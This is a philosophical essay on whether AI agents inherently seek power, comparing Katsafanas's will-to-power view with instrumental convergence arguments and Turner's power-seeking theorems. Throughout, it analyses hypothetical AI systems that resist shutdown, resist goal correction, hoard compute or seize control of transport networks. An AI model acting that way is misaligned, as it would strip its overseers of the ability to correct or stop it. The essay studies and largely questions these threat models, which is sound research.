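Agents based on language models are usually designed like the halting scheduler. The model generates text until it generates an end-of-turn marker. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program that gives it a task, carries out the steps it generates and feeds back the results. The program stops when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or when a limit on time or money is reached. A user supplies the object, and the activity normally ends once that object is achieved.

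A model with this design could still have drives. It could have picked up a standing disposition in training that the program usually cuts short but that might still affect how it carries out a task. To check, researchers could give a model spare time after it finishes a task and see whether it looks for more work of the same kind. They could also let it choose between an easy and a hard route to the same result.

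Anyone applying the argument to an AI model would first have to check the model's instructions. A developer can make almost any agent built on such a model restless by telling it to keep looking for faults and never stop. The agent would then find its own targets and carry on after each one, but deleting that one sentence from its instructions would end the behavior. It would be odd to treat an aim that depends on one sentence as part of what makes the system an agent.

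In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a numerical reward. Some tasks end, as a game of chess does, but in a task with no end, a system that has learned to gather points will keep gathering them. This behavior is like a drive in that no single success finishes it. But if easy points count as much as hard ones, the reward gives the system no incentive to seek resistance.

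Some learners come closer to Katsafanas's picture, in which people seek challenges that are hard but within reach, because their designers reward them for working on tasks at the edge of their ability. Designers also reward learners for reaching situations they failed to predict, which fits his picture less well. A learner could collect that reward forever by watching random static on a television, which is always unpredictable but gives it nothing to overcome. Designers normally add both kinds of reward to help the system learn, and the trained system may or may not keep seeking challenges when no such reward is available.

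Thick agency also requires an aim at stable self-approval. A language model can write a paragraph approving of what it has just done, and it can revise the paragraph when someone tells it more about how its training shaped its behaviour. But the paragraph alone doesn't show that approval influences what the model does. Researchers would have to check whether the new information also changed the model's later choices.

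When a system does show some features of a drive, people may have put them there on purpose. In *Beyond control: Will to Power in AI*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) argue that AI seems beyond control because of power relations in society, not because it is an independent entity. They distinguish four views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it is free of values. They hold that people can control it and that it is laden with values. They accept that AI may raise legitimate existential concerns, but trace these to the people and organisations who control it, whose motives may not match the public interest.

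In the case of the restless scheduler, their view directs attention to whoever told it never to stop and gave it access to the neighbouring school's files. This is sensible whether or not the scheduler is an agent by anyone's definition. But it doesn't follow that the school can still stop the scheduler, because the person whose motives explain its aim may no longer be able to take that aim away.

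## What would an agent that aims at overcoming resistance do?

Suppose the doubts about drives and machines are unfounded, and capable AI systems do aim at power because they are agents. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument would then be true. Whether anyone should fear such systems would still depend on what kind of power they aim at (premise 3) and how much they would give up to get it (premise 4).

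### Three kinds of power in four situations

Imagine that a bus company uses an AI system to win routes from city councils. The system wants the routes, and it also wants one kind of power for its own sake. No rule or instruction holds it back. In its first year it faces four situations:

- A council will renew a route if the system sends in a form, but the system could let the renewal lapse and compete for the route in an open tender.
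- The company offers it ten times the computing power it needs.
- The company plans to switch it off and install a successor.
- A firm with two old buses bids against it for a village route, with no hope of matching a serious offer.

| | System that wants capacity | System that wants to overcome resistance | System that wants dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form or tender | Sends the form | Enters the tender, if it thinks it can win | Takes whichever is surer to succeed |
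| Spare computing power | Accepts it | Accepts it only if its contests stay hard | Accepts it if it helps to win |
| Shutdown | Tries to prevent it | Tries to prevent it, to have more contests | Tries to prevent it, at least until it has won |
| Weak rival | Outbids it if the route is useful | Ignores it, or helps it to improve | Outbids it |

The system that wants to overcome resistance makes the oddest choices, but people sometimes choose the same way. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, describes a chess player who sees a checkmate in two moves but puts it off to prolong the game and try out a new strategy. He uses the example to show that players have aims besides checkmate. The bus system would leave the form unsent for a similar reason, since it wants the route but would rather have to overcome resistance to get it.

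Even the system that wants capacity would accept the spare computing power only if it also wanted to be ready for goals other than its present one. Capacity is the ability to achieve goals, so if only the present goal counted, computers that the system didn't need for bidding would add nothing to its power.

All three systems have some motive to prevent the shutdown, so a system's reaction to an off switch would be poor evidence of which kind of power it wants. Their motives differ, though. Shutdown would take away all the first system's capacity and all the second system's future contests. The third might not mind being switched off after winning every route it had set out to win, because Huddleston's definition of dominance requires only that an agent be dominant for a time.

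The system that aims to overcome resistance also wouldn't necessarily seek a struggle with the engineers. Katsafanas limits the aim to resistance that suits the activity in question. If the system's activity is bidding for bus routes, an engineer trying to shut it down might be just a nuisance, which it would remove with as little effort as possible before going back to its bids.

### Worthy opponents

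Suppose the bus system became far more capable and found a single command that would give it control of every transport network in the country. A system that wanted capacity would have a strong motive to use the command. So would one that wanted dominance, if running the networks were among its goals. But a system that wanted to overcome resistance might not use it, because doing so would be no challenge and would end many future contests.

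That is only slightly reassuring, because the system might still want the networks. It could choose a slower method that gave people a chance to fight back, but it would still be trying to win, since it aims to overcome resistance as well as meet it. If it won too easily, it might return some of the networks or show the defenders their mistakes. People would keep some of their power, but only because the system wanted opponents.

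*On Deriving and Defending an Axiology of the Will to Power* (Fincke, 2010) gives a kinder reason for keeping others capable. Fincke argues that a practice is valuable to the extent that it maximises the will to power, understood as a perpetual pursuit of challenges, in as many people as possible. An agent that accepted this would have reason to strengthen people even if it never meant to compete with them. However, an agent could seek resistance for itself without accepting this theory of what is worth doing.

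Whether such an agent would choose people as opponents depends on what it is driven to do. If it were driven to prove theorems, the resistance would come from the mathematics, and it might have little interest in people unless they interrupted it. If it were driven to bid, persuade or break into guarded computers, much of the resistance would come from other people. They learn from their defeats, form alliances and set traps, which could make them the most demanding opponents available.

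An agent that aims at overcoming resistance would need harder challenges as it became more capable. The best chess programs now easily beat any human player, so one that aimed at hard games would have to play another program or start without its queen. Small bus companies might similarly be too weak to challenge a very capable bidding system. The system could handicap itself, which would make it less dangerous, or take on a government, which would make it more dangerous.

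### The pilot and the clouds

A defender of premise 3 might reply that overcoming resistance usually brings the other kinds of power. *Nietzsche on Productive Resistance* (Siemens 2018) quotes Nietzsche calling happiness the feeling "that power grows, that a resistance is overcome", as though the two went together. They often do, as when a rower gets stronger by training against a heavier setting. But she can also injure herself by training too hard, and a company can become richer through an inheritance it did nothing to earn.

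Wanting capacity or dominance doesn't reliably involve wanting resistance either. Huddleston argues that an agent can want capacity or dominance and regret the resistance it meets. His pilot, who flies through clouds without aiming at them, would presumably be happy with a clear sky. Huddleston suspects that in many areas of life people want dominance and merely put up with the obstacles, and that in others they want capacity, which requires only that they could overcome an obstacle if one arose. He thinks denying this would require a strained Nietzschean idea that everything is connected, so that anyone who wants one thing should want everything.

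The pilot also shows how easily an observer could misread an AI system's behaviour. If a system gets past six layers of security to reach a file, it has overcome a lot of resistance, but that may not have been its aim. The observer would learn more by offering it the password. If the system accepts, the security was probably just an obstacle to reaching the file.

This makes it hard to defend premise 3 by changing what "power" means. Capacity on a large scale is clearly dangerous, but Katsafanas's theory of drives is meant to show that agents seek resistance. Huddleston's argument shows that someone can want capacity without seeking resistance. An agent that sought resistance would want some capacity, because it would otherwise lose every contest, but it would have a motive to stop acquiring more once its contests became too easy.

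### Does acting commit an agent to maximal power?

Premise 4 concerns the strength of the aim, and a constitutive aim can be weak. Katsafanas says that someone who plays chess intending to lose is playing a variant or a more complex version of the game, in which further aims modify or overrule the aim of checkmate. Further aims might likewise modify or overrule the aim at power, and a designer could try to give an AI such aims.

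Katsafanas has his own reasons for holding that power comes in degrees. If the same feature made an event an action and made an action good, every action would be good. He therefore argues that an event must aim at power to be an action but must achieve power to be a good one, and that some actions achieve more than others. But why should an agent bother to achieve much? As he points out, a person can aim to learn about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popularised account. He raises this problem against Velleman's claim that action aims at self-understanding, but it applies equally to power, and an AI system that was satisfied with a little power would not be very frightening.

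Katsafanas's main answer for power relies on his other constitutive aim, stable self-approval. Silk reconstructs the argument in his review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, roughly as follows:

1. In doing anything, an agent aims to approve of what it does, given full information about what caused the action.
2. Will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So, in acting, an agent becomes committed to approving of will to power.
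4. An agent that approves of an aim cannot justifiably decline to fulfil it as far as possible.
5. So, in acting, an agent becomes committed to maximal power.

Silk objects that approving of an action while knowing its causes is different from approving of those causes. For example, a man who apologised to a neighbour only because he was afraid of gossip can be glad he apologised and still think badly of the fear. An agent could likewise approve of its actions and dislike the will to power that helped cause them.

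An agent can aim to approve of whatever caused its action without aiming to approve of power, even if power was the cause. In Silk's example, someone aims to help the neediest person in the world, who happens to be his arch-enemy, Bert. It is doubtful that he aims to help Bert. Even an agent that did aim to approve of power might fail, because it might discover how large a part power had played in its actions and be appalled.

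The move from approval to the maximum seems to me the weakest part of the argument. As Silk observes, someone can reasonably approve of making money without approving of making as much as possible. He thinks Katsafanas was wrong to require a maximum at all. Horror films aim to be scary, and the scarier the better, but they need not aim at some greatest degree of scariness.

This last point helps Katsafanas as well as hurting him. If more power is always better by the standard of the aim, he can explain why some actions are better than others without proving that agents aim at the maximum. The same assumption would also support the modest prediction that an agent will choose the more demanding of two otherwise equal options. It would not tell us how much the agent would sacrifice for the more demanding one.

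### Can a weak aim win by being everywhere?

Katsafanas's second argument doesn't require any single reason to be strong. He accepts that power gives only pro tanto reasons, so a tired philosopher may have most reason to stop work and watch television. But he thinks that in the long run people typically have more reason to pursue the projects that offer more resistance, because power gives them a reason every time they choose.

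The argument depends on the number of reasons on each side. Suppose the philosopher has a hundred free afternoons. Power gives her a reason to work and a reason not to loaf on every one of them, while tiredness gives her a reason to loaf on perhaps thirty. If all these reasons have equal weight, she has more reason to spend her life doing philosophy than loafing.

Robertson disputes how Katsafanas counts her reasons. On Katsafanas's account, loafing also involves a little resistance, so power gives her a reason to loaf too. Philosophy offers more resistance, but that doesn't create an additional reason against loafing, just as a reason to help Ann isn't also a reason not to help Bob. Robertson also objects to giving every reason the same weight, which would make a reason to help someone in desperate need no stronger than a reason to carry on with a game of chess.

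A descriptive version of the argument avoids these objections because it makes no claims about reasons. A system with a faint preference for resistance would choose the harder option whenever its other goals left the choice nearly even. Over thousands of such choices, its behaviour could end up far from what its designers expected. But the system would still choose the easier option whenever another goal clearly favoured it. For example, a faint preference for resistance would not lead a system to harm people if it cared even moderately about not harming them.

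### Power's privileged status

Katsafanas also thinks power has a privileged status among values. Agents can't stop aiming at power but can revise their other values, so they should reject any value that conflicts with power. Robertson illustrates this with an imaginary woman called Christine, who values compassion, equality and the absence of suffering, among other things. Her values may be consistent with one another, but Katsafanas holds that at least some values of this sort conflict with power, and if so Christine should give those up.

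This is hard to reconcile with the claim that other reasons can outweigh power. Silk illustrates the problem with one of Katsafanas's own examples, in which someone could put a hand into a fire. Will to power gives the person a reason to do it, because it would provide some resistance. Katsafanas wants to say that self-preservation gives a stronger reason not to. However, by his definition, a value conflicts with power if it implies a reason to do something that power gives reason not to do. Self-preservation therefore conflicts with power, and values that conflict with power give no reasons, so it cannot outweigh power.

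Silk suggests that Katsafanas could repair his view by saying that a value conflicts with power only if the two clash in a sufficient range of circumstances. Few people are often in a position to put a hand into a fire, so self-preservation could keep its force and outweigh power when they are.

With this repair, whether an agent should keep a value depends heavily on where the threshold lies and on the agent's circumstances. Suppose the bus system values obeying its managers. If they hardly ever stop it from entering a difficult tender, obedience conflicts with power only occasionally, and the system may keep the value. If they stop it every day, the theory could imply that the system should reject obedience altogether, even though the value itself hasn't changed.

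### From having a reason to acting on it

Even if Katsafanas were right about all of this, he would have shown only that an agent has most reason to seek as much power as it can in the long run, not that it will do so. The word "committed" makes this difference easy to miss. Silk points out that Katsafanas often switches between what agents aim at and what they are committed to, and that his reasoning is much more convincing when applied to commitments.

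Robertson distinguishes two readings of "committed." If it describes how agents behave, then anyone who fully exercises her agency will reject values that conflict with power. But many people, like Christine, keep those values all their lives, so either the prediction is false of them or they regularly fail to exercise their agency fully. If "committed" means that agents should reject such values, then Christine is no counterexample, because people often fail to do what they should. But on this reading the claim does not predict what anyone will do.

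An AI system would act on this reason only if it believed it had the reason and that belief outweighed its other aims. A person can believe he has most reason to take the stairs, for example, and still take the lift every morning.

A system might also seek a great deal of power without such a belief, because it strongly aimed at power. Researchers could test for this directly by offering the bus system a series of trades. If it gave up one easy route for the chance to compete for an equally good one, its aim at overcoming resistance could still be weak, but giving up fifty for the same chance would be evidence for premise 4, regardless of what the system had reason to do.

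### JoJo

An agent could aim strongly at overcoming resistance and still pursue almost anything. Silk borrows the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a dictator's son who wholeheartedly endorses his father's sadistic values. Valuing murder and oppression is presumably compatible with willing power. Silk asks whether JoJo therefore has most reason to seek out and overcome whatever resistance his cruelty meets, and thinks Katsafanas needs to say more about how values give rise to reasons.

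Suppose JoJo has a sister who wants to rid the country of malaria. Mosquitoes become resistant to her insecticides, drugs stop working, and villagers distrust her staff. She may meet and overcome as much resistance as JoJo does. If both aim at power equally, that aim can't explain why she builds clinics and he builds prisons. Their other values must explain the difference, and the same would be true of differences between two AI systems with equally strong aims at power.

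Robertson raises a similar problem using the example of Fred, a serial killer who values little except killing. Katsafanas might reply that Fred will probably go to prison, where he would have fewer chances to overcome resistance. Robertson answers that this reply makes the case against murder depend on how likely Fred is to be caught, and that prison offers plenty of resistance too. Katsafanas accepts that his standard gives different results for different types of people, and he doesn't expect it to reproduce ordinary morality.

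Giving power a privileged status would not solve the problem and might make it worse. Agents would then have to reject values that conflict with power, and compassion is more likely to conflict with it than cruelty is. JoJo might be able to keep all his values, while his sister might have to give up the compassion that led her to fight malaria.

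## How does a built-in aim at power differ from instrumental convergence?

If AI systems had a built-in aim at power, its effect on a forecast of their power-seeking would depend on how much power they would seek anyway as a means to their other goals.

### Power as a means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His "drives" are not drives in Katsafanas's sense, because an AI would want their objects as means. Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. For example, reprogramming a paperclip-making AI to want as few paperclips as possible would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a motive to prevent the change.

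In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis to argue that the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the machine's goals might have nothing to do with people. Instrumental convergence suggests that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. People might be threats, and they are also made of matter the machine could use.

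In his official statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow accepts that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what getting it would take, and what the alternatives are. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

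Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. So replying that power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent machine assumes something about what the machine wants. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions.

### Measuring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the informal argument with theorems. It models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a numerical reward. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

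Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is defined for a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could expect to collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

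Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single outcome, the right branch leads to a choice of three, and the agent stays for good in whichever outcome it reaches. Each outcome has a value drawn independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent's POWER here is the average value of the best outcome it can still reach. That is 1/2 once it has entered the left branch, where there is only one outcome, and 3/4 once it has entered the right branch, where it can take the best of three.

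The right branch is also the better choice for 3/4 of goals, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best and three of them are on the right. This share would be the same for any other continuous distribution of values, but the POWER of the two branches would change.

Turner and colleagues show that a route can lead to more POWER without being the best route for most goals. In one environment they describe, one route leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of goals. Similarly, a hub airport may have flights to three cities, but a traveller who can fly directly to two of them would go through the hub only if she wanted to reach the third. Someone who wanted options for their own sake might go through the hub every time.

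### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues summarise their results by saying that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. "Most" here refers to the possible ways of assigning values to outcomes, not to the goals that engineers would actually choose. Suppose the outcomes at the fork are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, and the 0.9 falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues call such a set of reassignments an orbit. One option is better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the other.

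The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. The right branch contains a copy of the left branch, since the left outcome could be relabeled as one of those on the right. If going left is best for some goal, swapping the value of the left outcome with that of, say, the middle outcome on the right produces a goal for which going right is best. Different goals always produce different swapped goals, so going right is best for at least as many goals as going left.

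The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and there are usually many other states where it could end up instead. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will therefore avoid being shut down. Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. Under most reward functions, the player does better by staying alive, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's usual score.

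Counting every reassignment once is a convenient way to define "most", but some reassignments may be much more likely to occur than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also cover only optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Systems trained in complicated environments are rarely optimal.

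### Systems that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It instead considers whether someone could redirect a system by changing its settings, which might be a utility function, the rewards that developers use in training, or just a number. Suppose that each setting that makes the system favour A can be rearranged into n different settings that make it favour B, and that no two A-favouring settings share any of these. Then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. At the fork n is 3, so at least three times as many settings favour the right branch as the left, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only at least as many.

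A system can meet this condition without planning anything. One example in the paper is a system that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1. But a system that chooses A whatever its settings doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores so poorly that it never trains a player to leave the first room, so the designers can't redirect the player to other rooms by changing the rewards for treasures. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, while the first room contains only a key. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained player may stay in the first room. If the designers swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword.

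Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become easier to redirect in this way as they improve, because a useful method can train systems for many different tasks. Sufficiently advanced methods would then tend to produce systems that seek power. Turner and Tadepalli allow for exceptions, including systems that share human interests and systems that nobody can redirect. They also think there is less to worry about if people can redirect only a system's immediate actions and not the outcomes it eventually brings about.

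### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they support the fear of catastrophe. He argues that tending to avoid shutdown is not the same as tending to seek humanity's disempowerment. If a system were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it. But a system whose only goal was to save the whales might also prefer to stay on, and it would have more POWER in a position from which it could save more whales.

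His second objection is that the results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the left branch of the fork leads to a Dreamland with ten outcomes. Going left is now best for 10/13 of goals, or about 77%. If this were a good prediction of what AI systems would do, engineers could deal with the threat by telling them about Dreamland. A more natural reply is that a sensible system would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. In that case, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what a system will do, because its behavior depends on which differences it cares about.

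I find this a strong objection to arguments that count outcomes, but not every result depends on counting. Tarsney considers an agent that chooses between two positions, each of which lets it bring about certain probability distributions over final outcomes. Suppose one position, the better one, offers every distribution the other does and more. Then an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the better position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even run a small risk to get it. Splitting one outcome into ten would not help the worse position, because the better one would still offer everything the worse one does.

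Tarsney suggests that survival often gives an agent a better position of this kind. This assumes, as an idealisation, that a surviving agent could always get the results of its own death by doing nothing. Information is a clearer case, at least when getting it uses no resources, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely have this form, because nearly everything an agent does closes off some possibilities.

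Thorstad's last objection concerns what it would mean for a system to have had different values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning his values would favour a crime. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal, because he didn't get his values by picking at random from the possible assignments. Training doesn't pick a system's values that way either, so counting reassignments can't tell us how likely a system is to have bad values, though it remains open how reliably training will give it good ones.

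Even a system that wants power might not want it enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which often seek power without destroying their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom expects. He counts a choice as convergent if an agent with n options has a better than 1/n chance of making it. Choices that promote survival, self-improvement, new technology or the acquisition of resources don't generally meet even this low standard. He does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or offer more choices later.

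The fork illustrates the last of these biases, but Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having more power in any ordinary sense. A teenager may have many more careers open to her than a prime minister close to retirement, but the prime minister is far more powerful. More options can also be a burden, because they take time to think about and may make other people resentful.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power by default, but he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can also predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. This is because which option gives an agent more useful power can depend on what the agent wants. For example, an office will choose its summer outing by drawing one of four tickets, each naming a different place. Beth may either remove one ticket or add two for a place of her choice. If she would be happy anywhere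 but the go-kart track, she should remove that ticket, which guarantees her a good day out, whereas adding two beach tickets would still leave a 1/6 chance of go-karting. If she would enjoy only the beach, she should add two beach tickets, which gives her a 1/2 chance of going there, whereas removing a ticket for another place gives her only a 1/3 chance.

This problem largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence would be more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It would be of relatively little use for predicting the behaviour of systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful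 individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky.

### Adding a taste for power

Suppose the agent at the original fork also has a built-in aim at power, in that it values having options for their own sake. It gets a bonus of b × log₂(number of outcomes) for entering a branch, where b measures how much it values options. (Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's influence, takes a similar logarithmic form in simple environments.) The left branch has one outcome, so its bonus is b × log₂(1) = 0. The right branch has three, so its bonus is b × log₂(3), or about 1.585b.

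If the best outcome is on the right, the agent goes right with or without the bonus. If the left outcome is worth 0.9 and the best outcome on the right is worth 0.7, the agent goes left without the bonus. With the bonus, it goes right only if 0.7 + 1.585b is greater than 0.9, which means b must be greater than about 0.126.

If the values are uniformly distributed, as before, a bonus of b = 0.126 raises the share of agents that go right from 75% to about 90%, so it changes the choice of only about 15% of them. If b were larger than about 0.63, every agent would go right, because the bonus would outweigh any possible difference in value.

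The bonus also affects how much an agent would give up for power. Suppose this time that the best outcome on the right is worth 0.9 and the left outcome is worth 0.7. An agent without the bonus would give up as much as 0.2 to go right, while an agent with a b of 0.126 would give up as much as 0.4. So an intrinsic aim at power changes what an agent does only where power doesn't already serve its other goals, or where getting power would set those goals back more than it would help them.

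This makes it difficult to tell the two motives apart. An observer who sees a system go right learns little about whether it values options for themselves, because most systems that don't value them that way would go right too. She would learn more from trades like those in the bus company example. She could estimate b by raising the advantage of going left until the system switched.

The bonus models power as capacity, whereas Katsafanas argues that agents aim at power in the sense of overcoming resistance. An agent with this aim might ignore the number of outcomes and go left because the left branch offers more resistance.

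### Where the two views disagree

Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies, so it allows exceptions. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each over the other. A system that wanted only to be switched off would switch itself off at the first opportunity, but that wouldn't count against a claim about what most systems do. The power thesis is about all agents, so a single agent that didn't aim at power would refute it.

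The two views also differ on how much an agent's circumstances determine whether it seeks power. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to hoard resources or invent new technology, which would only delay the milk. If the roads were full of thieves, however, it might have reason to arm itself. A built-in aim at power would be present whether or not the roads were safe, though the circumstances would affect how the agent pursued it.

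Even where power is useful, an agent may not have to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings that another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An agent that wanted power only as a means could leave its friends' influence alone for as long as they deferred to it. So could an agent that wanted capacity for its own sake, but one that wanted to overcome resistance might be dissatisfied because its friends would offer none.

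An agent that wants power only to deliver your milk has no further use for power once you have the milk. This is reassuring only if the agent can finish its goal. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will always have a use for more computers. Even a modest goal might never be completely secure. If the agent wants the milk to stay in your fridge until breakfast, it could always make a blackout or a burglary slightly less likely, and it would stop only when further precautions were no longer worth the resources they took. An agent with a built-in aim at power would have a motive to keep seeking power even if nothing could happen to the milk.

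If power is only a means, engineers need not change a system's goal to stop it from seeking power, since they could instead make power less useful or more costly. They might also give it an aversion to power. Tarsney observes that if we know nothing about what an agent wants, an intrinsic aversion to power seems just as likely as an intrinsic attraction. The power thesis would upset that balance, because it would give every agent the attraction. (Whether an agent that begins by wanting power as a means would come to want it for its own sake is a further question.)

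### Agency plus circumstances

Katsafanas remarks that the instrumental principle is the best candidate for a constitutive feature of agency, which suggests a position between a built-in aim at power and instrumental convergence. On this view, agents by their nature aim to take the means to their ends, so they seek power when it is one of those means. Power-seeking would then result from both the nature of agency and the agent's circumstances, and power would still be a means.

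Unlike the power thesis, this position fits easily with the orthogonality thesis, because it places no limits on an agent's ends. But it doesn't make power a constitutive aim, because that would require every action to aim at power. An agent that deliberately switches itself off, for example, takes the means to its end while giving up all its capacity.

The instrumental principle is also quite weak. In Katsafanas's derivation, an agent aims to take *some* of the *necessary* and available means to its end. A delivery robot that has to get through a locked gate needs the code for that gate, but not the codes for every gate in the city, even though they might save it time later. If it charged its battery, loaded the parcels, and then gave up at the gate, it would have taken some of the necessary means to its end, and so it would have acted, without getting any code.

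Arguments that agents will seek power because it is useful need a stronger assumption, that the agent is good at choosing among means and follows through. For example, Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and he accepts that this is a substantive assumption. It may be true of some very capable systems, but something can be an agent without being that competent. The middle position therefore predicts serious power-seeking only when combined with facts about both the agent's skill and its circumstances.

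Whether the delivery robot would have a reason to look for the code is a separate question. If only ends worth pursuing can give an agent reasons, then the agent has no reason to seek power that serves only a worthless end.

Philosophers also disagree about whether means-end rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't, because abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of means-end rationality. Once the robot no longer wants to deliver the parcels, it isn't neglecting any means to something it wants. This seems right if the robot simply loses interest, but it is less convincing if the robot still wants to deliver them and is deciding whether to let an engineer give it a new goal. Refusing then looks like a means to its present goal, which may be why Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. If the paper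 is right, though, the instrumental principle would give a system less reason to resist correction, and less reason to gather power in order to resist it, than Bostrom supposed.

Engineers could deal with this kind of power-seeking while leaving the robot an agent. If they gave it the code for the gate, a robot that wanted the code only to deliver its parcels would have no reason to look for other codes.

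## Must an intelligent system come to want power for its own sake?

A delivery robot that wants power only as a means would stop looking for gate codes once it had the one it needed. But some writers expect that an advanced system would eventually want power for its own sake, whatever goal it started with. Their arguments are about intelligence in general, so unlike Katsafanas, they don't need to show that machines have anything like human drives.

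### Le's argument

In *What AI Wants*, the philosopher Vincent Le says that Bostrom doesn't rank the instrumental goals Bostrom expects almost any AI to share. Le thinks growth and mastery come first. He argues that people need power to get whatever they want, so "what we really want is power itself".

A book chapter, *Artificial Will*, puts the argument more compactly. A goal-directed system can reach its ends only by such means as cognitive enhancement, creativity and resource acquisition, which together make up power. Every end presupposes the pursuit of these means, so they are the true end of intelligence. The reasoning seems to have five steps:

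1. Any agent that pursues an end has to pursue means to it.
2. Power consists of the means to ends.
3. So any agent that pursues an end also pursues power.
4. If an agent would pursue something whatever its other ends were, that thing is its real end.
5. So power is the real end of every agent.

This argument is mainly about power as capacity. If it worked, it would therefore support a more alarming conclusion than Katsafanas's, and it would apply to any machine that pursued a goal.

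*Artificial Will* contrasts the argument with two other views of AI. Bostrom thinks that designers could give an AI almost any goal, while the philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals endlessly. According to the chapter, both refuse to look for common drives in the nature of intelligence because they think this would derive what ought to be from what is. That would be a poor reason, because "every intelligent system wants power" is a claim about what systems want, and it could be true even if none of them ought to want it. But Bostrom's defenders can reject the argument without relying on any claim about what ought to be.

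### Fuel and destinations

Step 3 is acceptable only as a weak claim. A violinist needs a violin and a baker needs an oven, but it doesn't follow that there is one thing they both need. We could call both the violin and the oven "power", but then "everyone pursues power" would mean only that everyone pursues some means or other, not that everyone pursues the same means.

Even if a single means served every end, step 4 would be false. Suppose a woman drives to Leeds on Monday to see her mother and to the coast on Saturday to swim. She needs fuel for both journeys, and would need it to drive anywhere else. If fuel were her real end, she would have a reason to fill the tank and stay at home. But she would happily leave the tank empty if a friend offered her a lift on Saturday.

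Step 4 would also give agents far too many real ends. Everything an agent does takes time, and nearly every goal requires it to survive for a while, so by the same reasoning time and survival would be real ends too. Le denies this about survival, describing it as a means by which a living thing can will power for as long as possible. But survival is needed about as widely as power, so he needs some other reason to treat survival as a means and power as an end.

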